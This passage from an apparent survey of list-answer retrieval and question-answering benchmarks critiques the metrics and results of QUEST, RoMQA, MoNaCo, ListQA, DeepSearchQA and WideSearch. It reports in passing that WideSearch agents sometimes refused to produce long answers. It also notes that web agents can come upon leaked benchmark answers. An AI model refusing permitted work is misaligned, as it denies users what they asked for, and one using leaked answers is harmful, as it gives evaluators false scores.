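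The same study ran the retrievers on its made-up collection of attribute lists. LogiCol's recall fell to 1.7% on the set queries, while BM25 found 83.7% of the answers. The researchers take this as a sign that progress on QUEST came largely from matching topics, not from applying the conditions. However, LogiCol found only 1.5% of the answers even when the query had a single condition, so its low recall on the set queries is little evidence of how it handles "and" or "not". The made-up descriptions also favour BM25, because the query and the correct descriptions contain exactly the same words.

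In another test, the researchers asked models to rank a pool of articles, containing all the correct ones and ten wrong ones, with the correct articles first. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, scored 0.89 out of 1 on QUEST. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is finding the articles, not judging them. They may well be right, but the test was easy. With about ten correct articles per question, roughly half the pool was correct, and five of the wrong articles came from the bottom of BM25's results, whereas a real search returns far more near misses.

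### Worst-case scores in RoMQA

Zhong and colleagues score each group of related questions, such as the three about pianists, by its worst result. For a group, or cluster, of questions q₁ to qₙ:

worst-case F1 = min(F1(q₁), …, F1(qₙ))

A system that scores 90, 80 and 30 on the pianist questions averages 67 and has a worst-case score of 30. The researchers then average the worst-case scores over all clusters. The table gives results for the version in which a system chooses from 100 candidates.

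| System | Average F1 | Worst-case F1 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 100 candidates | 33.5 | 12.8 | 20.7 |
| Searches for evidence | 63.8 | 37.9 | 25.9 |
| Receives gold evidence | 95.0 | 83.4 | 11.6 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude from such falls that the models are not robust to changes in a question's conditions. But the minimum of several scores is below their average whenever the scores differ. Clusters have roughly three to five questions, and if scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of four is on average about one standard deviation below the mean. A standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible on a scale of 0 to 100, would produce a fall of about 26 points even if the four questions were unrelated.

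The first row of the table shows the same thing without any assumptions about the spread. A system that accepts every candidate ignores the question's conditions, so a change of wording cannot affect its choices. Its score still falls by 20.7 points, only because some questions in a cluster have fewer correct candidates than others. A better baseline would group unrelated questions at random and take the minimum in the same way. Only a larger fall in the real clusters than in the random groups would show that changing the conditions causes special difficulty.

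One of the paper's training experiments gives better evidence that the worst-case score measures something the average doesn't. The researchers trained one model on 2,695 unrelated questions and another on 2,695 questions that came in whole clusters. In the version of RoMQA without candidates, the models' average precision at 10 was nearly the same (27.0 and 26.3), but the worst-case figure was 1.6 for the model trained on unrelated questions and 11.7 for the one trained on clusters. In the version with candidates, their worst-case F1 scores differed by only 0.4 points.

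The gold-evidence result is optimistic, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, because the evidence includes only sentences that support one of the question's conditions. If the question asks for pianists born in Paris, the evidence for a pianist born in Tarbes includes a sentence saying that he is a pianist, but not the one about his birthplace. The model can reject him because a sentence is missing, without having to work out that someone born in Tarbes was not born in Paris. The rise from 63.8 to 95.0 therefore overstates how much a realistic improvement in search would help.

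### Searching more than once

A dense retriever normally turns a question into one vector. If the answers lie in very different passages, no single vector can be close to the vectors of all those passages. Chen and colleagues found that four existing retrievers did worse as the vectors of the correct passages moved farther apart. They trained a retriever to produce several vectors in turn, search with each, and merge the results. On artificial data with widely separated targets, it found every target for every query, while a one-vector model did so for at most 21% of queries.

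The gain on real questions was much smaller. Across four base models, complete recall on QAMPARI rose from 6.4–11.7% to 8.4–11.9%. The researchers point out that correct passages for the same question tend to be similar, which leaves less room for improvement than in the artificial data.

Qian, Chen and Choi (2026), in *RVR*, search in rounds instead. Their method, whose name stands for "retrieve-verify-retrieve", works as follows:

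1. A retriever returns 100 passages for the question.
2. A language model, Qwen3-30B, reads each one and decides whether it is relevant.
3. The system adds up to six of the approved passages to the question.
4. A second retriever searches with this longer query. In training, it learned to find correct passages that were missing from the ones it received.
5. The system keeps the approved passages and fills the remaining places, up to 100, from the new results.

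The table shows results on QAMPARI's 1,000 test questions with the strongest of three base retrievers. Search-R1 and Tongyi DeepResearch are search agents that write their own queries.

| Method | Questions with every answer in 100 passages | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Base retriever | 26.1% | 62.3% |
| Retriever trained on QAMPARI | 29.3% | 66.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch with the trained retriever | 21.3% | 58.1% |
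| Search-R1 with the trained retriever | 27.0% | 61.0% |
| RVR | 33.7% | 68.7% |

RVR also took about nine seconds per question, while Tongyi DeepResearch took more than five minutes with the base retriever. But the comparison is a little unfair to the agents because it scores the passages they collected, not the answers they would have given. Also, if an agent stopped early, the researchers filled the remaining places with results from its last query. Qian and colleagues suggest that the agents did poorly because they were trained mainly on multi-hop questions, not on compiling complete lists. If so, training a model to follow a chain of facts does not necessarily make it good at gathering many answers.

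On the same test questions, RVR's answer recall of 68.7% is a clear improvement on BM25's 54.6% with 100 passages, though the two papers may differ in how they treat alternative names. RVR still missed at least one answer for about two thirds of the questions. Its first round found an average of 7.5 distinct answers per question, and the second added only 0.7. Further rounds brought almost no improvement.

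Part of the problem is the checking step. About two thirds of the passages that Qwen3-30B approved did not contain a gold answer, and it rejected about a quarter of the passages that did contain one. When Qian and colleagues replaced it with a program that knew the gold answers, results kept improving over five rounds. After two rounds, though, perfect checking raised complete recall only from 33.7% to 36.3%, so the search had not found most of the missing answers.

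Results were much worse on QUEST, which the researchers used to test whether the method works on unfamiliar questions. RVR raised average recall from 26.6% to 30.5% but found every answer for only 6.0% of questions. These figures are not comparable with the 41.9% for GritLM and LogiCol, because RVR searched nearly 26 million short passages instead of about 325,000 articles. Ordinary training on QAMPARI lowered the average recall of all three base retrievers on QUEST, in one case from 23.8% to 18.7%.

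### Familiar answers come first

Retrievers may also favour answers they already associate with the question. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight dense retrievers on pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer. For a question about the citizenship of the Indian politician Mukul Roy, one sentence said he was a citizen of India and the other said Bulgaria. Both sentences address the question equally directly, so a retriever that matched only the subject and relation would favour neither. The retrievers favoured the more familiar answer in 62.5% to 94.6% of cases.

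In a harder test, the familiar answer appeared in a sentence about something else, such as "Mukul Roy died in India". The largest retriever still ranked this sentence above the one about Bulgarian citizenship 65.0% of the time. These percentages cover only cases where the model already favoured the familiar answer, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary searches.

A preference for the true answer does no harm when a question has only one. Avigad and colleagues used QAMPARI to test questions with several true answers, comparing answers that a model found likely with answers to the same question that it found unlikely. All eight retrievers tended to rank evidence for the likely answers higher. Well-known answers may be easier to find because they appear in more Wikipedia passages, but the paired sentences show that familiarity can matter even when the passages are otherwise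 identical. For a list question, this would push obscure answers down the ranking. Larger retrievers may not correct the problem, since the two largest in the study were among the three with the strongest preference for familiar answers.

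## Language models answering from memory and from supplied evidence

In the QAMPARI experiments, an answer was probably missing because either the search missed a passage or the reader overlooked the answer in it. Large language models complicate this diagnosis because they can answer many questions about Wikipedia from memory. Researchers can separate the effects of memory from those of searching and reading by asking the same model the same questions in three settings.

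| Setting | What the model receives | Why it might miss an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The question | It doesn't know a fact, or fails to use it |
| Retrieved documents | The question and search results | The search missed the evidence, or the model misread it |
| Gold evidence | The question and the correct evidence | It misread the evidence or combined it wrongly |

Suppose a model answering from memory leaves *Amerika* off its list of Kafka's books. If it adds the title after receiving a passage that names it, the model had failed to recall the title, and if it still leaves the title out, it failed to read the passage correctly. If it includes *Amerika* when given that passage but not when given search results, the search probably failed to find the evidence.

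The settings don't separate the causes perfectly. A model given documents can still use facts it remembers to fill gaps in its reading. Gold evidence can also remove part of the reasoning. For MoNaCo's question about the fathers of Oscar-winning actresses, the evidence identifies each father, so the model no longer has to work out whom to look up. The difference between two settings is therefore only a rough measure of how much one weakness lowers performance.

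Some researchers give the model the whole source text, including the irrelevant parts. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) compares this with supplying retrieved extracts, using three models on BABILong, a test that scatters facts through long documents. The models scored 2.5 to 4.1 points higher with the full text, although the confidence intervals overlapped. Such a comparison can't show how many of the remaining errors come from misreading unless the models are also tested with gold evidence, meaning only the passages needed to answer.

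### MoNaCo from memory

Wolfson and colleagues asked 15 models all of MoNaCo's questions without giving them any documents, and used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68.1 | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5 | 66.4 | 59.0 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 62.3 | 53.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o | 57.4 | 47.0 | 49.0 |
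| Llama 3.1-405B | 55.0 | 46.3 | 47.7 |

The best model was o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. It got 38.7% of the questions entirely right. Its F1 of 61.2 also includes credit for partial lists and for numbers that were close, so it doesn't mean that o3 found 61% of the answers. If the gold answer is 50 and a model answers 40, for example, the judge's instructions set precision at 0.8.

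Scores fell as questions required more intermediate answers or more Wikipedia pages. o3 and GPT-5 did about as well as the other models on questions that needed few pages, but their lead grew on questions that needed more than 20 pages. They may store more of the facts, or they may be better at keeping track of many facts at once. A test in which models answer from memory can't distinguish between these explanations.

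The way a model sets out its work also matters. Seven of the 15 models do not reason at length by default. Asking them to think step by step did not help, and neither did examples with short explanations. But adding 21 examples with every intermediate question and answer written out improved all seven by 1.3 to 6.1 points, with GPT-4o gaining the most. The examples showed a method but did not supply the facts needed for the test questions, so some of GPT-4o's original errors probably came from how it used its knowledge.

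### MoNaCo with documents

Wolfson and colleagues ran two of the models in all three settings. The table gives their F1 scores.

| | From memory | With 20 documents from BM25 | With gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.0 | 37.3 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 47.7 | 35.1 | 58.8 |

Gold evidence added about 10 points, but both models still scored below the 61.2 that o3 reached without documents. Missing facts therefore explain only part of GPT-4o's difficulty. Wolfson and colleagues attribute the rest to the reasoning over long inputs that MoNaCo requires.

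That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish how much of the remaining 41 points it accounts for. Some of the shortfall may come from mistakes in the gold answers or the judging, and nobody measured how well people do on the complete questions. The gold-evidence prompt also left out the worked examples that had helped GPT-4o when it answered from memory. The researchers did not give o3 the gold evidence, so the result of about 59 is weak evidence of how stronger models would do.

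GPT-4o scored 11.7 points lower with the BM25 documents than with no documents, and Llama scored 12.6 points lower. The search was poorly suited to the task. It ran once on a collection of 80 million paragraphs, tables and lists, and returned 20. The average MoNaCo question draws on 43 pages, so 20 documents often could not contain all the evidence needed. The question about Oscar winners also didn't include the names of the actresses or their fathers, so the search could not use them.

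Poor search results explain why the documents didn't help, but not why they made the answers worse, since Wolfson and colleagues told the models that they could ignore irrelevant documents. The models seem to have relied on them anyway and left out answers that they would have given from memory. GPT-4o's recall fell by 12 points and its precision by 9. A single round of search similarly hurt Gemini 3 Flash's performance on 2WikiMultihopQA.

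### Newer results on MoNaCo

The highest scores for answering from memory are still from 2025. The *MoNaCo Leaderboard* lists o3 first, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Wolfson and colleagues gave o3's score of 61.2 as the best in July 2026. Much stronger models have appeared since o3, so this score is a poor guide to what the best current models could do.

The newest results are for systems that search in several steps. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them on the full set of questions. All eight used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, and the same fixed collection of documents, so the differences come from how the systems organise their searches. Their F1 scores ranged from 35.9 to 61.2. The top score, from HyMem, is the same as o3's, but the two are not comparable because *PANINI-DR* used a different judge, had it assess each answer three times and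 kept the highest F1.

A recalculation gave credit only for correct items that a program could find in the evidence each system had saved. Scores fell to between 27.5 and 45.8, with HyMem dropping from 61.2 to 38.8. Some of the lost credit was probably for answers that the model produced from memory. But the program looks for matching text, and a percentage or an average that a system calculated may not appear in any document. Systems also differ in how much evidence they save. The drop in scores is therefore an unreliable estimate of how much the systems answered from memory.

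Turali and colleagues' own system, PANINI-DR, came fifth on MoNaCo with 54.9, although its lists were the most precise. On a benchmark where each question asks for one hard-to-find entity, it answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 49% for HyMem. Both systems used the same underlying model, so this is good evidence that finding one hard-to-find answer and gathering many are different skills.

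### ListQA from memory and with the source page

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had 34 models answer ListQA questions from memory. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 did best, with an F1 of 36.5. It scored 44.5 on questions that ask only for names and 24.9 on those that also ask for details about each item.

The 36.5 understates what models could do at the time of testing, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.7 with extended reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro has no standard mode, so its 24-point lead over GPT-5.4 could come from reasoning or from knowing more. Extended reasoning added between 2.7 and 9.2 points for the eight models tested with and without it. If Gemini 3.1 Pro gained a similar amount, most of its lead comes from knowing more.

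The pattern of errors also suggests that memory is the main difficulty. Every model did better on questions about facts that never change than on questions restricted to certain years. Models were also weakest on African and Asian subjects. Facts about these subjects, and facts that hold only for certain years, are likely to appear less often in the English-language texts that models learn from.

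The researchers then gave nine models the Wikipedia page that each question came from. The table shows five of them under standard inference.

| Model | From memory | With the source page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 80.5 |
| Magistral Small 24B | 15.8 | 63.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3 | 37.6 |

Supplying the page raised scores by 34 to 65 points, far more than extended reasoning had. Gemma 4 31B scored much lower than GPT-5.4 mini from memory but higher when both had the page. With the page, Claude Opus 4.6 did almost as well on questions that ask for details as on the others, scoring 82.8 and 86.0. From memory, it had scored 22.4 and 43.0, so the details were much harder to recall than to extract. Ministral 3 3B, a very small model, still scored 15 points lower on the detailed questions when it had the page.

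Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that memory is the main bottleneck. The evidence supports this for strong models on this benchmark, but the gains from supplying the page somewhat overstate how much forgetting lowers scores. The page contains the same table that the annotators used, so it gives a model both the facts and the benchmark's version of the list. ListQA reports no results with retrieved documents, so the experiment shows how much a perfect search would help, but not how much an ordinary one would.

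### Why the two benchmarks disagree

With gold evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 50 points on ListQA, reaching nearly 85, while GPT-4o gained only 10 on MoNaCo and stayed below 59. Much of the difference probably comes from how much the model still has to do once it has the evidence. A ListQA answer is in one table, and the model mostly has to pick out the right rows. MoNaCo questions have a median of 53 intermediate answers, and 45% require an operation such as counting, averaging or taking a maximum.

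Small reading errors accumulate over that many facts. If a model reads each fact correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a five-item list entirely right 90% of the time, but all 53 intermediate answers only 34% of the time. This calculation exaggerates the difference, since a list of the three most common professions can still be correct despite a few errors. But a model that reads well by ListQA's standard can still make mistakes on most of MoNaCo's larger questions.

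MoNaCo's final answers are also easier to guess, so models score higher from memory and have less to gain from supplied evidence. One question is whether left-wing parties in Europe are more likely than right-wing ones to have women as leaders. The full answer draws on 719 pages, but a model that guesses yes or no has an even chance of being right. A guess at which bodies nominated a film for its stunts is much less likely to be right. Answering from memory with extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 52.0 on MoNaCo and 38.3 on ListQA, even though MoNaCo's questions involve many more facts. The two benchmarks score answers differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

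No model has a gold-evidence score on both benchmarks, and the models that did best with ListQA's source pages are much newer than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B, which are from 2024. The weaker models on ListQA also made many errors when given the right page, so some of the apparent difference between the benchmarks may come from progress between generations of models.

List length has little effect on scores, at least for short lists. On ListQA, models typically scored only one to three points higher on lists of three items than on longer ones, and their scores hardly changed between four and eight items. Wolfson and colleagues asked GPT-4o, again from memory, all the list questions that MoNaCo uses as intermediate steps. They found a similar pattern, but scores fell sharply on much longer lists.

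| Answers in the gold list | Questions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | 4,812 | 68.9 | 61.1 |
| 6–10 | 1,312 | 72.8 | 65.6 |
| 11–20 | 1,064 | 73.1 | 61.7 |
| 21–100 | 1,206 | 80.1 | 53.5 |
| 101–500 | 137 | 79.8 | 27.6 |
| More than 500 | 18 | 80.8 | 2.5 |

Recall stays above 60% for questions with up to 20 answers. ListQA's lists all have 20 or fewer, so it can't measure how hard it is to produce a very long list.

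A better test of what limits models on MoNaCo would give them the intermediate answers that people wrote for each question instead of the gold documents. The models would then only have to filter, count and compare those answers. Any remaining errors would come from these steps, while those that disappeared would have come from reading the documents.

### Short but accurate lists

On the longest lists, GPT-4o's precision rises to about 80% while its recall falls to 2.5%. For a list of 600 items, that corresponds to a response of fewer than 20 items, 15 of them correct. Precision may rise partly because more answers count as correct when the gold list is longer. The low recall is harder to explain by missing knowledge alone, because Llama 3-70B, which was less accurate at every length, recalled 19.0% of the answers on the same 18 questions. GPT-4o probably stopped well before it had listed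 every correct answer it could produce.

On the full MoNaCo questions, all 15 models had higher precision than recall, by 7 to 13 points under the basic prompt. Some of this gap could come from the scoring, because the judge's instructions give partial credit for a nearly correct number under precision but don't mention any for recall. The separate test of list questions did not use this judge, and GPT-4o and Llama 3-70B still had higher average precision than recall at almost every length.

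On MoNaCo, supplying gold evidence did not narrow the gap between models' precision and recall. GPT-4o's precision was 10 points above its recall when it answered from memory and 11 points above with gold evidence, and Llama 3.1-405B's gap also grew slightly. This suggests that the models did not leave items out only because they did not know them. They may have overlooked items in the long input or stopped listing too soon.

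Huang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SciHorizon-Gene*, used multiple-choice questions to test 27 models on human genes. Some questions have several correct options, such as a gene's alternative names, its related proteins or the tissues where it is active. Precision was almost always higher than recall. Every correct answer was listed among the options, so failure to generate them cannot explain the omissions. Huang and colleagues suggest that models choose the answers they are most confident about and omit other valid ones.

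Across the models, F1 correlated more strongly with recall (0.96 to 0.97) than with precision (0.69 to 0.86). Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that recall is what limits completeness. The gap may only reflect that the models differed more in recall than in precision.

Huang and colleagues also asked models which standard terms from the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do, apply to a given gene. When they gave the models abstracts of articles about the gene, average precision stayed about the same, but recall and F1 tended to fall and the models produced more unsupported terms. The abstracts were not gold evidence, because an abstract may describe a function without using the official term. The result is closer to the BM25 test on MoNaCo, where loosely relevant text also lowered recall.

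Language models often give short, accurate lists when they choose the length themselves, but their lists on ListQA were neither short nor accurate. When people graded the answers of three models, precision was lower than recall for GPT-5.4 (34.6 and 37.2) and Qwen 3.5 122B (15.5 and 19.1), and almost equal to it for Claude Opus 4.7 (38.5 and 38.3). The models returned between five and seven items on average, while ListQA's gold lists average 4.7. One likely reason is that the prompt told models to expect 3 to 10 items, which left them much less choice about when to stop. Models that knew only one or two of the items may have guessed the others.

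F1 can favour a longer list over a more cautious one, even when most of the added guesses are wrong. The system that returned 10 answers to a question with 13 gold answers got 8 right. If it adds five guesses and only two are correct, its precision falls from 0.80 to 0.67, but its F1 rises from 0.70 to 0.71. A person using the list may prefer the shorter version, but can't tell from its precision that five answers are missing.

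## Search agents on the live web

In the Wikipedia experiments, researchers chose the document collection and usually the number of passages a model would read. A search agent on the live web makes more of these choices itself, so a bad answer can come from planning poorly, failing to open a file, misreading a table or stopping the search too early. The final score rarely shows which of these happened.

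### Collating, merging and stopping

DeepSearchQA is meant to test three abilities that, according to Gupta and colleagues, earlier benchmarks fail to isolate. The first is collating items from many sources when no single page has the full list. The second is merging duplicates by recognising when two names refer to the same thing. The third is deciding when to stop searching without any confirmation on the web that the list is complete. This requires the agent to distinguish items it has not found yet from items that do not exist.

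One of their examples of a real need, a list of all the mRNA vaccine trials that began in 2024, would require all three. The same trial might appear under different names in a registry, a press release and a news story. A search might find nothing new because the list is complete or because the query was badly worded.

The benchmark probably tests these abilities unevenly. Duplicates may have little effect on scores, since the judge's instructions don't mention them. Nearly all the sample tasks in the paper draw on a closed list of candidates, such as US states, EU countries, eight named games consoles or the botanists in one section of a library. An agent can stop after checking all 50 states, so these tasks mainly test whether it can find the right figures and apply the conditions, not whether it can judge when an open-ended search is complete.

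Stopping also involves deciding what to do with doubtful items, and the best choice depends on the score. Suppose an agent has returned r answers, c of them correct, and the gold set has g. The formula for F1 then simplifies to 2c/(r + g). If the agent adds one more answer that has probability p of being correct, its expected F1 becomes 2(c + p)/(r + g + 1). This is an improvement whenever

p > c/(r + g)

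which is half the current F1. A system with 8 correct answers out of 10, on a question with 13 gold answers, has an F1 of 0.70, so it gains on average from any guess with more than a 35% chance of being right. Exact set match rewards more caution. If the items are independent, an agent should include a doubtful one only when it is more likely right than wrong. An agent tuned for F1 will therefore pad its lists more than one tuned for exact sets, even if both know the same facts.

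### Missed items and padded lists

Kaggle, Google's data-science competition platform, ran ten systems on DeepSearchQA for the January 2026 paper. The table shows six. The "items missing" column is the remainder after the three outcomes that Gupta and colleagues report, and it includes some responses that also contain wrong answers.

| System | F1 | Fully correct | Items missing | Complete but padded | Nothing correct |
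|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 81.9 | 66.1% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 79.0 | 65.2% | 12.6% | 8.1% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.9 | 56.6% | 20.8% | 9.9% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5 | 73.2 | 59.4% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 19.9% |
| o3 Deep Research | 66.5 | 44.2% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40.2 | 24.0% | 21.2% | 4.2% | 50.7% |

The leading agent's F1 is almost 16 points higher than its share of fully correct responses. The difference comes from the 24% of responses that were partly correct, which averaged an F1 of about 0.66. Gupta and colleagues attribute the gap to two opposite failures. Sometimes the agent misses obscure items, and sometimes it finds all the correct items but keeps adding wrong ones. Making the agent search longer may fix the first problem but worsen the second.

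The choice of measure also affects the ranking. GPT-5 got more answer sets exactly right than Gemini 3 Pro but had a lower F1, because it also returned more responses with no correct answers.

Three failures that the paper describes in detail fit neither explanation neatly. In a question about freight in EU countries, the Gemini agent identified the right candidates but couldn't find the tonnages, so it estimated them and ranked the countries wrongly. In the second case, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet of airport punctuality data, reported that it couldn't open Excel files, and gave up. The Gemini agent found the same data, kept searching elsewhere and got part of the answer. In the third case, GPT-5 Pro listed the botanists in a library's collection but didn't remove those who had held a certain professorship. Gupta and colleagues call this a stopping failure, but the agent had found the whole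 list and failed to filter it.

Running an agent several times raised the share of fully correct responses from 67.2% with one attempt to 74.5% with two, 81.7% with four and 85.7% with eight. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers combined the attempts. If they counted a task as solved when any attempt was right, these figures are an upper limit on what a user would get, because a user with eight different lists wouldn't know which to trust. In that case, the agent must also have often failed the same tasks twice, since two independent attempts with a 67% chance each would solve 89% of the tasks rather than 74.5%.

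### Which systems had comparable tools?

Gupta and colleagues compare products built for long research, such as Gemini Deep Research Agent, with general models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The main text doesn't specify which search tools each model had. GPT-5 Pro evidently had web access, since it found the airport spreadsheet, but it had no way to open it.

The Claude results are the hardest to interpret. Wizwand's *Deep Search Question Answering on Deep SearchQA* (2026), a web page that collects published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 80, twice its score in the paper. The page doesn't name its measure, but it is probably F1, because the page's figure for Gemini 3 Pro matches the paper's F1. The simplest explanation for the gain is a different set-up, most likely with better search tools.

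This weakens one of the paper's main conclusions. Gupta and colleagues interpret the steep drop in scores from the leading systems to the weaker ones as a "reasoning threshold", and infer that cheaper models lose their usefulness abruptly. If a change of set-up can move one model from 40 to 80, some of that drop may be due to tools rather than reasoning. It is safest to read the January table as a comparison of complete products on the day of the test.

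### Why whole tables fail

WideSearch compares models more fairly because it gives each one the same two tools, a Bing search and a page reader. Wong and colleagues ran every task four times, and the table shows the averages. They tested the models as single agents and as teams, in which a lead agent splits the task and passes the parts to other agents working in parallel. They also tested three commercial assistants, which used their own browsing tools.

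| System | Perfect tables | Row F1 | Cell F1 | Searches per task | Pages read per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one agent | 4.5% | 34.0 | 52.6 | 13.3 | 5.8 |
| o3, team | 5.1% | 37.8 | 57.3 | 26.7 | 16.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one agent | 2.3% | 31.7 | 57.9 | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, team | 3.6% | 38.5 | 62.2 | 27.6 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, commercial assistant | 4.3% | 36.6 | 59.1 | not reported | not reported |
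| One person (20 tasks) | 20.0% | 69.2 | 82.4 | not reported | not reported |

In tests by Wong and colleagues, the best system produced a perfect table 5.1% of the time, while people working alone completed only 20% of their tables. The systems' scores on individual cells approached 80 with enough retries, so Wong and colleagues conclude that finding individual facts is not the main problem.

The 5.1% and the score near 80 are compatible because they measure different things. The 5.1% is the average result of a single run by a team of o3 agents. The score near 80 comes from taking the best of 128 tables that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 produced for each task, which is only possible for someone who already has the gold table. Even then, fewer than 20% of the tasks had a perfect table among the 128. One wrong cell fails a whole table, and the average table has 1,470 cells. An agent that got 99.8%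 of cells right, with independent errors, would produce a perfect table of that size only about 5% of the time.

As a single agent, Kimi K2 produced perfect tables in 1.1% of runs. If every task had offered that same chance, it would have solved about three quarters of them within 128 attempts. Most tasks therefore seem to have been beyond it however often it tried. Even its best attempts, with a cell score of 80, had about a fifth of the content missing or wrong, so the claim that individual facts are easy to find is only partly right.

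A person working alone, with one attempt per task, did about as well as the best of Kimi K2's 128 attempts, although people tried only 20 tasks. Wong and colleagues say that several people who check one another's work can come close to 100%. They made the gold tables this way, so the claim is partly true by construction.

Agents' main error on WideSearch was leaving out answers. Recall was well below precision in every part of the benchmark, as it was for models answering MoNaCo questions. One reason is that the agents searched little. People opened an average of 44 pages per task in the separate study of human effort, while o3 working alone opened about six, although it also saw summaries of other pages in its search results. When a first search failed, agents often gave up and answered from incomplete results or from memory. They also sometimes overlooked part of the request when they broke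 it into searches. Some failures were more basic, including badly formatted tables, incorrect tool commands and refusals to produce such a long answer.

Working in teams raised the cell score of all seven models by 3 to 7 points but changed the share of perfect tables by at most two points. More searching recovers missing rows but does less to remove the last few errors, and each additional source can introduce new ones.

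### A puzzle before the table

WideSearch names most of the things an agent has to look up, so it has plenty of breadth and little depth. Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepWideSearch*, combined the two by adapting existing questions in two ways:

- They took 85 puzzles with a single answer and asked for a table about that answer. One puzzle describes a Chinese athlete through his titles and a change in his sport's rules. The agent has to identify the badminton player Lin Dan and then list his competition results from 2010 to 2020.
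- They took 135 WideSearch questions and replaced a name with a puzzle that the agent has to solve first.

Identifying the hidden entity takes 4.2 steps on average, compared with 1.2 in WideSearch, and the average table has 414 cells. These constructions put most of the deep reasoning at the start, although Lan and colleagues describe each piece of information as needing it. Once an agent knows that the athlete is Lin Dan, it can look up each tournament separately. In the Seattle Storm question, by contrast, every player leads to a further lookup.

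The best system tested, the open-source agent WebSailor running Claude Sonnet 4, produced a perfect table 2.39% of the time. Its cell F1 was 32.9, and it identified the hidden entity in 70.9% of runs.

The two kinds of question help separate depth from breadth. The table averages results from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro across runs with and without search tools.

| Source of the question | Hidden entity identified | Cell F1 |
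|---|---|---|
| Single-answer puzzle | 33.3% | 9.0 |
| WideSearch question | 88.8% | 34.8 |

If a table about the wrong entity scores zero, the average cell F1 after a correct identification is about 27 on the first kind (9.0 divided by 0.333) and 39 on the second. Failing the opening puzzle explains much of the difference between the two rows, but the systems filled in the tables badly even after identifying the right entity.

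Search tools also helped more with the puzzle than with the table. GPT-5 identified 58.4% of the entities from memory and 74.3% with WebSailor, while its cell F1 rose only from 21.7 to 26.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better without tools than in any of the three agent systems, partly because it often made incorrect tool calls or produced invalid tables. In about a quarter of cases, an agent gathered more text than the system could handle.

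### Scores in 2026

The newest results on DeepSearchQA are far higher than those in the original paper. In June 2026, Anthropic reported an F1 of 94.2 for Claude Mythos 5, with 87.0% of the sets fully correct, in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. Mythos 5 padded 3.8% of its responses, got nothing right in 3.2%, and left items out of the remaining 6% or so. Both failures Gupta and colleagues identified were less than half as common as for the leading agent in January.

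In July, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reported a slightly higher F1 of 95.0 for the company's new model. The difference between Kimi K3 and Mythos 5 is within Anthropic's margin of error of about 1.3 points, so the top models are hard to separate at this level.

Errors in the gold answers also matter more when scores are this high. Gupta and colleagues do not estimate how many answer sets contain mistakes. Some of the 13% of Mythos 5's responses graded as not fully correct may be right, or may have failed because a source has moved.

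An agent searching the live web can also come across a benchmark's answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a list of blocked sites and a scan for leaked answers on BrowseComp, a single-answer test, but describes neither for DeepSearchQA. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports no results on either test, so the summer scores don't show what the company's newer models can do.

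Progress on WideSearch is less clear. LLM Stats, a site that compiles benchmark results, listed Kimi K2.6 first of eight models in June 2026, with a score of 0.808, but doesn't define the score. If it were the share of perfect tables, the model would have succeeded four times as often as a person working alone, so it is more likely a cell score. Kimi K2 averaged 54.4 out of 100 on that measure in 2025, so even on this more cautious reading the improvement is large. The DeepWideSearch results date from October 2025 and cover older models, so they are better evidence of where agents fail than of how often the best current agents fail.

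### The same systems on BrowseComp

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions, each asking for one fact or name that is hard to find. If tests with many answers measure a separate ability, some systems should do well on DeepSearchQA and poorly on BrowseComp, or the reverse. The table compares four models from 2026 with scores on both. The BrowseComp score for Mythos Preview comes from R&D World (2026), and the others come from Anthropic and Moonshot AI.

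| Model | BrowseComp | DeepSearchQA, fully correct | DeepSearchQA, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 91.2% | not reported | 95.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 87.0% | 94.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 87.9% | 86.9% | 94.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 84.8% | 93.1 |

Kimi K3 ranks first and Opus 4.8 last on both BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, and the two Mythos models are too close to separate. The gap between first and last is 6.9 points on BrowseComp and 1.9 F1 points on DeepSearchQA. F1 gives partial credit and BrowseComp doesn't, so the share of fully correct answer sets on DeepSearchQA is a better match for BrowseComp scores. On that measure, each of the three Claude models scores within about one point of its BrowseComp result.

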